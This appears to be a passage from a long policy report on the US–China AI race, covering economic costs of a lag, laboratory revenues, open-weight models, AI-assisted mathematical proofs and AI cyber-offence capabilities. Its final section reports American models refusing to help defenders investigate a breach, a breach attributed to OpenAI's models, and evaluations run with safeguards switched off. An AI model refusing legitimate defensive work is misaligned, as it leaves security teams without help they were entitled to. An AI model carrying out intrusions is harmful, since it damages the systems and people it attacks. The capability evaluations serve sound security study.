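All eight estimates assume that AI can replace human labour only in part. The ninth, by the economist Robin Hanson in 2001, assumes that machines can do everything people do, which raises growth to 45% a year or more. An economy growing at 45% a year was 17% smaller six months earlier, so a six-month lag would cost over $5 trillion a year. The Council excludes that case from its analysis. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that some laboratory heads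 expect growth of 10 to 20% a year. If two percentage points of that were ordinary growth, a six-month lag would cost about 4 to 8% of GDP. CNAS adds that economists tend to be more cautious because chips, data centres and adoption all take time.

For any given estimate of AI's effect, the figures in the table are closer to a maximum than to a best guess. They are calculated as if the whole gain depended on having the newest model. Businesses spend years reorganising around a technology, and the Council of Economic Advisers notes that much of the productivity growth of the 1990s came from investments made in the 1970s and 1980s. A company can do much of that reorganising with the second-best model and switch to a better one later. The figures are also based on the assumption that Americans can't use the leading model until an American company matches it.

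### Would American users have to wait?

That last assumption matters most, and it may well be false. By the Council's figures, private investment in AI between 2013 and 2024 came to roughly $50 billion in the European Union, against more than $470 billion in the United States. Europe trails badly as a producer, but its firms can buy American models without waiting for European equivalents.

If a Chinese company took the lead, the cost to Americans would depend on what it did with its best model.

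| What the Chinese leader does | American users | American AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the weights | Get the model at once and pay only to run it | Model developers lose rents, while cloud and chip firms still earn |
| Sells access | Get the model at once and pay a Chinese company | Model developers lose customers at home and abroad |
| Withholds it from Americans | Wait for an American equivalent | Model developers keep their customers at home |

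The full delay applies only in the last case, in which American developers face no Chinese competitor at the frontier in their home market. The largest losses in productivity and company profits therefore can't both happen in full, because the first requires China to withhold its best model from Americans and the second requires China to sell it to them. Adding the worst figures for each overstates the combined loss.

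Nobody outside the Chinese government knows which case is most likely, and the government may not know either. China has published model weights only while behind the United States, so its past releases don't show what it would do in the lead. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source and openness" but also asked for security and control. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China cites reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models.

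The US government could impose the delay itself. The two committees' Republican chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and out of high-risk operations in critical infrastructure. While American models lead, such a ban costs the affected users some money. If Chinese models led by six months, it would also put those users six months behind. If the ban covered a quarter of the economy, that delay would cost about $28 billion a year on the Goldman Sachs estimate, even if China published everything. There may be good security reasons to accept that cost.

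Even if a Chinese company sold access to a closed model, many American companies would refuse to send customer records to a Chinese server. For them, the model would be nearly as unavailable as one withheld from sale, unless an American cloud firm could host it under licence.

### What American laboratories earn

Anthropic's revenue run rate, which scales the last few weeks of sales up to a full year, was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Its recorded revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion, more than half of it from the third quarter. OpenAI's run rate was over $40 billion in August, according to You and Bye's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026), and about $50 billion at the end of November, according to The Wall Street Journal. You and Bye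 found that the two companies' combined run rate tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026.

Chinese laboratories earn far less from their models than American ones. In the prospectus for its Hong Kong listing, Z.ai reported revenue of about $43 million for 2024, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was around $1 billion. The House Homeland Security Committee says leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses, which state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute help them bear.

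Anthropic's revenue is much larger than its rent, because most of that revenue goes on computing and staff that would be employed elsewhere if the company shrank. The company had an operating loss of $8 billion, according to *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth* (Deutscher, 2026). Its finances have since improved, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the third quarter. Applied to the run rate, that comes to about $9 billion a year, or 0.03% of American GDP. Even if all of it were rent, it would be less than the smallest delay cost in the table. Larger sums would be at stake later if the laboratories turned their growth into profit.

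The national loss also depends on who pays the rents. Suppose American laboratories earn $100 in rents, $67 from American customers and $33 from foreign ones. If freely published Chinese models drive prices down until the rents disappear, shareholders lose $100 but American customers save $67, so the country is $33 worse off. If a closed Chinese model takes over the same customers at the same prices, the Americans pay their $67 to a Chinese company instead, and the country loses the full $100. A published Chinese model would therefore hurt American shareholders about as much as a closed one, but hurt the United States much less.

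The split in the example is close to the real one. About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese newsflash on the filing. At the October run rate, a third would be $27 billion a year. About 47% of 2025 sales went through partners such as Amazon and Google, which take a share. Those partners would lose some of that income if Claude fell behind, though a cloud company can resell whichever model its customers want.

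When an AI laboratory falls behind for a few months in a fast-growing market, its growth seems to slow before its sales fall. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models fell behind OpenAI's in practical quality for part of the summer of 2026. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45% in three months, which was slow only by its own standards. He also mentions a possible seasonal dip and customers' unease about how long Anthropic keeps data from its Fable models, so the cause of the slowdown isn't certain. A lag of several years, or one in a mature market, could be much worse.

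### Cheap models and who profits from them

The best American models have similar prices. Companies usually charge by the million tokens, which are fragments of words, and Anthropic and OpenAI both have a top list price of $40, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Asia Society found that the Chinese models released in early 2026 sold for about a tenth of American prices. Models with open weights may be free, so that users pay only for the computers that run them.

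That makes open models a difficult business. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) explains that a customer can run downloaded weights without using the developer's cloud, so the developer has to keep its costs low. Where the licence allows, other firms can host the same weights and undercut the developer, which pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Developers have started looking for ways round this. The House committees found that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, which they describe as the start of a phase of making money from users who came for the low price.

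Frontier laboratories can still charge much more because failures are expensive. A PitchBook analyst told Axios that Claude Opus 4.8 can cost less per completed task than rivals with lower prices, since customers spend less on repeat attempts and on people to check the work (*Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO*, 2026). Suppose a cheap model costs $1 per task and succeeds 60% of the time, while a frontier model costs $10 and succeeds 90% of the time. If a person charges $50 to redo each failure, the cheap model costs $21 per task on average and the frontier model costs $15. If the person charges $20, the cheap model costs $9 and the frontier model $12. The two cost the same when the person charges $30. Frontier models therefore keep their premium in work such as law and engineering, where mistakes are expensive to fix, and lose it in routine customer service.

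American companies already use Chinese models. Airbnb told House investigators that customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid the Chinese developers anything. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a base model from Moonshot, and the public learned of this only when an independent developer identified the base model.

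Investigators picked these three companies, so they can't show how common the practice is. Spending figures can't either, because downloading the models is free. Airbnb and DoorDash saved money, Anysphere sold a product under its own name, and Airbnb ran its models on servers in the United States. American firms can therefore benefit from Chinese models, provided they don't sell models themselves.

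CNAS divides the industry into infrastructure (chips, data centres and cloud services), models, and the applications that companies build on top of them. Chip companies have already earned large revenues from the boom. CNAS considers it very uncertain whether model developers will find lasting profits and how much of the market "good enough" AI will take. If models become a commodity, profit should move to the other two layers. American companies are strong in both. Google, Microsoft and Amazon together hold more than half of the world market for cloud infrastructure, according to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*. Losing the lead in models alone would therefore cost the United States less than losing it in chips and cloud services as well. But the first loss could lead to the second if foreign customers who choose Chinese models go on to rent Chinese clouds.

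The House chairmen fear that Chinese models will repeat the problem of Huawei and ZTE equipment. Small American telephone companies bought that equipment because it was cheap, despite official warnings, and Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen argue that models will be harder to remove, since a company can adapt and rename one and build it into other products. DoorDash's evidence only partly supports them. The company estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but said it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately. The chairmen also complained that the United States had no open model with a comparable mix of price, performance and flexibility. Amazon published the weights of Ergo eleven days later, but the best Chinese open models are still ahead of it.

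Williams (2026), of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, warns in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper Chinese open-weight models. Even while their models stay three to eight months ahead, American companies earn less from that lead when the follower's product is free and good enough for half of the customer's work.

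### Investment and share values

Investors in American AI companies have already paid for rents that don't yet exist. Parekh puts Anthropic's market value in late November 2026 at about $1.2 trillion and OpenAI's last private valuation at $1.25 trillion. Anthropic's market value was about 130 times its annualised adjusted operating profit. For comparison, CSIS reports that Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi were together worth $1.22 trillion at the start of the year.

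If losing the lead halved the value of the two American laboratories, their owners would be about $1.2 trillion poorer. Adding this to the lost rents would count the same money twice, because a share price is the market's estimate of future profits. But share prices could fall in an afternoon, on news that a rival had caught up, even though the rents would disappear over years.

The larger risk is the harm that a sharp fall in Anthropic's sales would do to others. EconoTimes reports that the company has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026. Some contracts require it to pay even if it doesn't use the capacity. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that Anthropic owes at least $269 billion to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also resell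 its models. If its sales fell sharply, these companies would lose a customer they had borrowed and built to serve, as well as part of their resale income, in the same quarter. Construction firms, chip suppliers and pension funds would be hurt next.

CSIS estimates that American GDP grew by only 0.1% in the first half of 2025, excluding information-processing equipment and software. Excluding them overstates how much growth depended on AI, because the money and workers would otherwise have gone elsewhere and much of the equipment was imported. But the estimate does show that recent growth relied heavily on one kind of spending, which depends on confidence.

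Losing the lead could start a fall in AI shares, but investors could also lose that confidence while American models were still the best in the world. CSIS worries mainly about overvaluation, and a price war between American laboratories would hurt their shareholders as much as a Chinese breakthrough would.

### Influence over other countries

CNAS warns that if America's competitors won a large share of the world AI market, they would gain powerful economic leverage over other countries. For now, the United States holds much of that leverage. Its government already uses technology to bind allies together through Pax Silica, a partnership on AI supply chains whose members include Japan and Qatar. CNAS wants Washington to make access to American technology conditional on American security interests.

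A supplier's bluntest option is to cut a customer off. With a closed model this is immediate, since the company or its government can block an account and the customer's software stops working. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in its stock market filing that Washington could restrict its dealings with China-linked customers and that Beijing could limit access to American models in return.

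Downloadable weights greatly weaken this power. As IANS notes, a customer with a copy can keep using the model whatever the developer later decides about newer versions. The developer can then threaten only to withhold the next model. That does the customer no harm on the first day, but the harm grows each month as the frontier advances, unless another supplier provides a substitute. Faster progress strengthens the threat, so a supplier of open models gains leverage as AI improves, though it never gains a closed supplier's power to cut customers off immediately.

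If Chinese open models displaced American closed ones around the world, Washington would lose the ability to cut countries off from the models they use. Beijing would not fully gain that ability, because countries can run open models on their own servers. Governments that fear American pressure have noticed this, and each time Washington uses its leverage, it gives them another reason to download open models. Washington would keep its leverage over chips, however. Anthropic could not cut off a ministry that runs Kimi on its own servers, but the ministry may still need an American export licence for those servers.

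A supplier can also set standards. Developers learn its tools, build products around its models and teach others to do the same, until switching becomes inconvenient. More developers now build derivative models on Chinese bases than on American ones, Chan told Congress, and teams from Japan to Africa use models from Alibaba and DeepSeek. Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent are also expanding their cloud services in emerging markets. The House Homeland Security Committee quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe the aim as "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". It is unclear how much the models themselves lock users in. DoorDash's experience suggests that a model is usually easy to replace, but that replacing the systems around it takes longer. A country that also rented its data centres from Huawei would find it much harder to switch.

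The third power is over content. A model's training affects how it describes Taiwan, which sources it trusts and what it declines to discuss, and millions of people may read its answers without knowing who made the model. The owner of a closed model can change those answers overnight for every customer. Users can retrain a model if its weights are published, as the American search company Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025. Perplexity trained R1 to answer questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors, then published the result. But retraining removes only the slant that somebody has found, and few small companies or ministries would have the staff to look for it. The House committees also warn that ordinary tests may miss some of the ways in which Chinese models behave differently.

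All these kinds of influence depend more on who uses a country's AI than on whose model scores highest. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, a paper from Georgetown University's CSET, describes a rivalry increasingly focused on the global AI ecosystem. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the United States will cede that ecosystem to China unless it makes safer open models a national priority. The United States could lose influence even if its laboratories keep their lead, if most of the world settles for cheap Chinese models. It could also fall some months behind in models and keep much of its influence, as long as other countries still ran their AI on American chips and clouds.

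## What would the United States lose in science and technology?

Anthropic expects faster research to give the country with the best models "a widening lead" in all the technologies that matter to national security. A lead is hard to widen, because a constant lag in models produces only a constant lag in discoveries. The gap grows only if the leader's scientists keep working faster than the follower's. The best evidence on whether this happens comes from mathematics, where AI made extraordinary progress in autumn 2026.

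### Proofs by machine

In September 2026 an OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. China National Radio's *国产大模型攻克世界级数学难题，AI正在改写数学研究* (2026) reports that OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model on 6 October. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a Harvard mathematician working at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

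The Riemann proof runs to more than 250,000 pages, according to Harrison Dupré's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026). Nobody had to read them to know the proof was right, because Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code within a day and that several independent programs confirmed the logic.

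Models on general sale also produce new mathematics. GPT-6 Astra proved the main theorem of *Explicit restricted isometries with $k=m^{2/3-o(1)}$* (2026) in one attempt. The problem was to construct, without random choices, a matrix that compresses a signal so that it can still be recovered. With *m* measurements, matrices built this way had long been limited to signals with roughly √*m* non-zero entries. The new matrices raise that limit towards *m* to the power 2/3, which for a million measurements would be a rise from about 1,000 entries towards 10,000.

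The Chinese result closest to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution came in the same month and concerned the Ghys conjecture. This 1995 conjecture holds that all chaotic systems of a certain class are equivalent to simple algebraic ones. In *Codimension-one holomorphic Anosov diffeomorphisms*, Zhang (2026) proved a case that covers every such system in three complex dimensions, with help from an internal version of Intern-S2, a model from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Yicai Global's *Chinese Scientists Use Shanghai AI Lab's Scientific Model* called it the first world-class mathematical problem solved with a Chinese model.

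Zhang provided much of the direction. The model's first attempt was a 400-page report with some promising ideas and some dead ends. He picked out the promising ideas and had the model develop them over many rounds. A team at Peking University then used AI agents to translate the proof into Lean. This took about five days, up to 100 agents at once and about 550,000 lines of code, according to *我科学家首次用中国大模型攻克世界级数学难题* (朱, 2026).

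### How many months behind?

TCSExam, published on 5 November by researchers at Moonshot, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, provides a direct comparison of models. It is a set of 100 research problems in theoretical computer science that a machine can mark. Some of the results, reported in 字母榜's *姚期智杨植麟联手，让数学家松了一口气* (2026), are below. A score above 100% for constructions means that a model beat the published records on average.

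| Model | Theorems proved | Problem-solving programs | Constructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.0% | 64.7% | 104.9% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 38.3% | 54.1% | 98.6% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 11.7% | 48.7% | 95.5% |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 5.0% | 49.1% | 97.7% |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 5.0% | 43.8% | 86.2% |

The American lead is large in proofs but small in constructions, such as building a network with as many links as possible under given rules. Not every American company shares it, since xAI's model came well behind Kimi. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, helped write the exam, but any bias from that should have favoured its own models. The small sample is a bigger problem. Astra proved 14 of 20 theorems with one attempt at each, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. The Kimi models' scores are averages over three attempts at each theorem.

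Kimi's score for theorems rose by 27 points in the three months or so between K3 and K3.1 Pro. At that pace Moonshot would match Astra's 70% around February 2027. Two models are a weak basis for a trend, but the figure is close to Mozilla's estimate that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months in the length of task they can finish. (Mozilla campaigns for open source.)

It is harder to estimate when a Chinese model could match the Riemann proof. By Raschka's figures, flagship open-weight models since 2024 have generally come out two to six months after the first closed model with the same general score. Counting from 20 November, that gap would point to a date between January and May 2027. But Kimi K3 did worse on very hard mathematics than an OpenAI model released seven months earlier, and companies may use their best models privately before releasing them. Summer 2027 or later is a more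 reasonable guess for a Chinese model that could find a proof of this difficulty. No one will be able to test this on the Riemann hypothesis itself, because any model can now look up the proof.

Expert help can make up for part of the gap. Kimi K3 proved three of the 20 theorems in TCSExam without hints, and seven when given the intermediate results and an outline of the argument. Zhang also guided Intern-S2, though more loosely, and that guidance may be why a Chinese model contributed to a major result while most Chinese models were still failing at proofs they had to find alone. A country with good mathematicians and a slightly weaker model may therefore lose less than the test scores suggest.

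### The bottleneck formula

Mathematics suits AI unusually well. Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner, told *Nature* that in almost every other field AI makes errors nobody can check, according to 字母榜. Mathematicians also don't have to wait for experiments.

Most research is a mixture of work that AI can speed up and work that it can't. Suppose AI makes a share *f* of a project *s* times as fast and leaves the rest alone. The rest still takes 1 − *f* of the original time, and the accelerated part takes *f*/*s*. The whole project therefore speeds up by

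1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

If AI does half of a ten-month project ten times as fast, that half shrinks from five months to two weeks, but the other half still takes five months. The whole project takes five and a half months, which is about 1.8 times as fast as before.

The leader's advantage in research can grow because AI does more of the work, even if the leader's models get no faster relative to the follower's. At an early stage of AI progress, the leader might have *f* = 0.5 and *s* = 10, and the follower, with weaker models, *f* = 0.4 and *s* = 5. Their research speeds up by 1.8 and 1.5 times, so in a decade the leader gets through about three and a half more years' worth of research, measured at the old speed, than the follower. If *f* later rises to 0.9 for the leader and 0.8 for the follower, with *s* unchanged for both, the speed-ups are 5.3 and 2.8 times, and the leader gets through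 about 25 more years' worth in a decade.

That supports Anthropic's "widening lead", provided the follower stays at the lower figures. If the follower reaches the leader's *f* and *s* six months later, it falls behind by only about 1.2 years of research at the old speed, which takes under three months at the new speed. The gap then stops growing.

The table shows how much a faster model is worth when *f* is the same in both countries.

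| Share of work AI can speed up | Leader's speed-up (*s* = 10) | Follower's speed-up (*s* = 5) | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.22 | 1.19 | 2% |
| 50% | 1.82 | 1.67 | 9% |
| 80% | 3.57 | 2.78 | 29% |
| 90% | 5.26 | 3.57 | 47% |
| 99% | 9.17 | 4.81 | 91% |

A lead in AI would bring a new medicine only slightly sooner if laboratory tests and clinical trials take up most of its development. For example, a medicine might take ten years to develop, with three spent reading, designing molecules and analysing data, and seven on tests and trials. If the leader's AI cuts the three years to 0.3 and the follower's cuts them to 0.6, the leader's drug arrives after 7.3 years and the follower's after 7.6, less than four months later. Better AI doesn't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for two years. Similarly, if a test batch takes three months to pass through a chip factory,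 each production line gives the engineers four rounds of results a year, however quickly AI interprets them.

More computing power doesn't remove this limit. *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), asks whether a country with ten times its adversary's AI computing power could make discoveries decisively faster. The United States has about seven times as much as China. If that made *s* seven times as high, 35 instead of 5, research would speed up by 1.9 times instead of 1.7 where *f* is 0.5, and by 8 times instead of 3.6 where *f* is 0.9.

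Microsoft's chief executive, whom Pruet and colleagues quote, wants to fit the next 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25, a tenfold speed-up. Aschenbrenner describes a similar speed-up for the military, with a century of progress in under a decade. Even an infinitely fast AI could not speed up work tenfold unless it took over tasks that now take at least 90% of the time.

The formula may underestimate how much AI can speed up experimental work. A good model can help a laboratory choose better experiments, so that it needs 20 instead of 100, and simulation can replace some experiments entirely. Either change raises *f*. Countries can also speed up the remaining work by other means, such as recruiting patients faster or building more test lines. A follower with *f* = 0.5 and *s* = 5 that also doubled the speed of its laboratory and factory work would do research 2.9 times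 as fast as before, compared with 1.8 times for a leader with the better model but the old laboratories. China's manufacturing capacity could matter more than its models in fields like these.

### What the laboratories show so far

Nobody knows what *f* is for chemistry or chip design. In February 2026, Pruet and colleagues wrote that there were "very few measurements" of AI's effect on science and no sound way to project it. They called for large studies. By then, generative AI had shown promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, but it had produced no confirmed breakthrough.

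Experts also disagree about whether AI will speed science up or slow it down. Optimists expect AI to connect findings from distant fields and to run a growing share of the cycle from hypothesis to experiment. Sceptics point out that science has become less productive for its size as the number of papers has grown, so more papers may not help. Kapoor and Narayanan, two of the sceptics, warn that AI could even slow science by extracting good predictions from wrong theories, which researchers would then keep for longer. The proofs of autumn 2026 show that AI can make original discoveries, but they came from a field in which *f* may be close to 1, and they are weak evidence of what AI could do in a biology laboratory.

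Even in mathematics, a bottleneck has appeared after AI produces a result. In September, 25 Fields Medalists warned that mathematicians may not have time to check AI's results, identify the new methods in them and absorb them into the subject, according to China National Radio. After Astra proved the theorem on compression matrices, the people working with it still had to work out why the proof worked, and they completely rewrote the paper.

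### What stays in the country that finds it

Other countries can use published research immediately. TCSExam includes 30 conjectures, all of them unsettled when its team chose them. By the time Kimi K3.1 Pro and a DeepSeek model took the exam, the American company OpenAI had published counterexamples to two. The Chinese models found these online for free, rewrote them in the required format and got credit for them. No model in the exam settled a conjecture by itself.

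If a Chinese laboratory had published the Riemann proof, American mathematicians would likewise have had the theorem the same day, and the United States would have lost mainly prestige. Even some military money pays for public knowledge. A US Air Force research grant supported the work on compression matrices, and both the paper and the Lean code are public. However, OpenAI has published the 722 manuscripts but not the model that wrote them. Other countries can use those results, but OpenAI can also use the model to produce more.

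A patent makes the knowledge public but keeps the profits at home. The inventor has to describe the invention, and in return can stop others from selling it, usually for 20 years from the date of filing. A lead of a few months can therefore bring years of profits. Suppose American and Chinese laboratories would have found the same drug six months apart, and that it earns $500 million a year in rents during the 12 years of patent life left after approval. American patients can buy the drug whichever laboratory files first, but that laboratory gets $6 billion and the other gets nothing.

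Process knowledge, the know-how that makes a factory work, spreads much more slowly. Chinese models are months behind American ones, but Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei's chips provide 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2026, and 2% in 2027, after years of heavy Chinese state investment. Some of that gap comes from export controls, and some from the difficulty of making and running chipmaking machines. But much of this know-how isn't American. Anthropic's list of the companies behind the lead in chips includes TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands. If American AI speeds up chipmaking, these foreign companies will get part of the gain.

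A country can keep a discovery secret, though perhaps not for long. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years before academics described it openly. Pruet and colleagues think AI may shorten the life of such secrets, because a country with a good enough model can rediscover an algorithm or a weapons-physics technique without stealing it. They also point out that research inside a data centre is nearly invisible from outside. A country behind in AI could therefore lose its own technical secrets sooner and take longer to learn of its rival's discoveries.

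People can take unpublished knowledge with them, and access to the best models may now influence where they work. Zhang held a research post in Stockholm, but he developed the main ideas of his proof while visiting the Shanghai AI Laboratory, where he could use an unreleased version of Intern-S2. Alpöge, likewise, was working inside Anthropic. The mathematicians who used GPT-6 Astra on compression matrices didn't need to join OpenAI, because it sold the model and gave one of them free access. These are only three cases, but they suggest that a lead attracts researchers more strongly when the leader doesn't release its best models. If Chinese laboratories pulled ahead and stopped publishing their weights, some American scientists would have a reason to move to Shanghai.

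## What does first access to a stronger model give in cyber operations?

Being first matters more in hacking than in most of science. A country can still make full use of a mathematical proof it gets six months late, but if it learns of a software flaw six months late, it may find that someone has already fixed the flaw or used it to break in. The value of a few months' lead is therefore easiest to observe in cyber operations.

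American and Chinese organisations run much of the same software, such as the Linux operating system, so a flaw in one country's computers often exists in the other's too. Whoever finds the flaw first can report it to the developer, who fixes it with a patch that protects everyone who installs it, including rivals. Or the finder can keep it secret and use it to break into other people's systems until somebody else discovers it. A country with a stronger model can find more of these flaws before its rival does, so it gets to make that choice more often.

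### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and this ability would soon spread. The company gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use so that they could fix their software before anyone else had a comparable model. Defense One (2026) reported in June that the programme had grown to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

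The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Developers have patched both. On 22 May Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

Mozilla's Firefox browser offers the clearest comparison of results before and after access to Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, had found 22 flaws in two weeks, according to Anthropic. Mozilla then found and fixed 271 while testing Mythos Preview. In April it fixed 423 security flaws from all sources, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Anthropic puts April's total at almost 20 times the monthly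 average for 2025, so that average was about 22. If both comparisons are right, Mozilla was already fixing some 60 flaws a month in early 2026, and April's total was about seven times as high. Part of the earlier rise came from Opus 4.6, and part may have come from Mythos Preview, which many partners had used for several weeks before the launch.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attacker must find a flaw and then build a working attack on it, called an exploit. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats these as separate skills. For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one scale, much like the ECI. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Comparisons that had rated the two models as equal relied on results from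 an early version of Mythos Preview, or on tests where both models scored close to the maximum.

The gain in finding flaws is much less clear. Twenty-one notable organisations recorded serious flaws at 2.4 times the 2025 rate in April and 3.6 times in May. But Project Glasswing also sharply increased spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The maintainers of curl, one of the world's most heavily audited pieces of software, had reportedly used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one more flaw, of low severity. Epoch AI concluded that the model probably improved discovery by raising fewer false alarms and better identifying which flaws were serious.

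The security expert Bruce Schneier is harsher. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he calls the belief that Mythos finds flaws better than other models "just not true" and objects that Anthropic won't release the details. There is independent evidence on exploitation. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran its own tests, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

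If weaker models can find most of the same flaws, first access gives an attacker less exclusive knowledge than the Firefox figures suggest. It still lets the attacker exploit flaws that a rival with a weaker model can only find.

### How long the lead lasted

Anthropic's lead over other American companies was short. By 25 June OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6, and the Trump administration had asked it to limit the release to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the government had made such a request before a launch. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that one version, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 76.5% on ExploitBench, a test of exploitation. Mythos 5, Anthropic's slightly stronger successor to Mythos Preview, scored 78%. OpenAI therefore had a comparable model within about eleven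 weeks of the Mythos Preview launch. By August, Defense One was describing "a growing family of models with similar capabilities" from Anthropic, OpenAI and others.

Chinese developers needed longer. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, ran two tests on Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web programs and measures how far the model gets towards full control of the target. "The Last Ones" is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The table also includes Z.ai's own ExploitBench result for GLM-5.3, announced in August.

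| Result | GLM-5.2 (June) | Kimi K3 (July) | GLM-5.3 (August) | Strongest American models (July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 54% | 76% |
| Full code execution, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | Not reported | 20 on average |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | Not reported | 28.5 |
| Complete simulated attacks, out of 10 attempts | Not reported | 1 | Not reported | 6 to 7 |

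The most serious outcome is full code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved it in 41 tasks. That doesn't prove it can't, but a true success rate above about 7% is unlikely. The strongest American models succeeded about half the time. The gap is less absolute in the network attack, because a model with a 10% success rate has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. On a real network, though, the failures might alert the defenders. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately included a route for the attack. The result shows that Kimi K3 can attack a small, weakly defended company once it has a foothold, but gives little idea of how it would do against a bank.

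As in the GLM-5.2 comparison, the testers switched off the American models' safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal without special access may therefore get more help from the weaker Chinese model than from a stronger American one that refuses. Refusals can also hinder defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's staff used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach by OpenAI's models after the American models they tried first refused to help.

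Kimi K3 did worse in these tests than its general scores would predict. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be a reason. A White House adviser had accused Moonshot of training the model on Claude's outputs, which would contain little about exploits because Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests. If that is right, blocking such requests slows a follower down, but perhaps not for long. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 practice on cyber tasks in controlled environments, and it scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench as GLM-5.2 had two months earlier.

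GLM-5.3 also scored 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly ahead of Mythos 5, and the Axios article called it nearly as good at hacking as American models. Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially saturated, so it is a poor test of that claim. On ExploitBench, where the best models still have room to improve, GLM-5.3 was more than 20 points behind.

### Estimates of the gap in months

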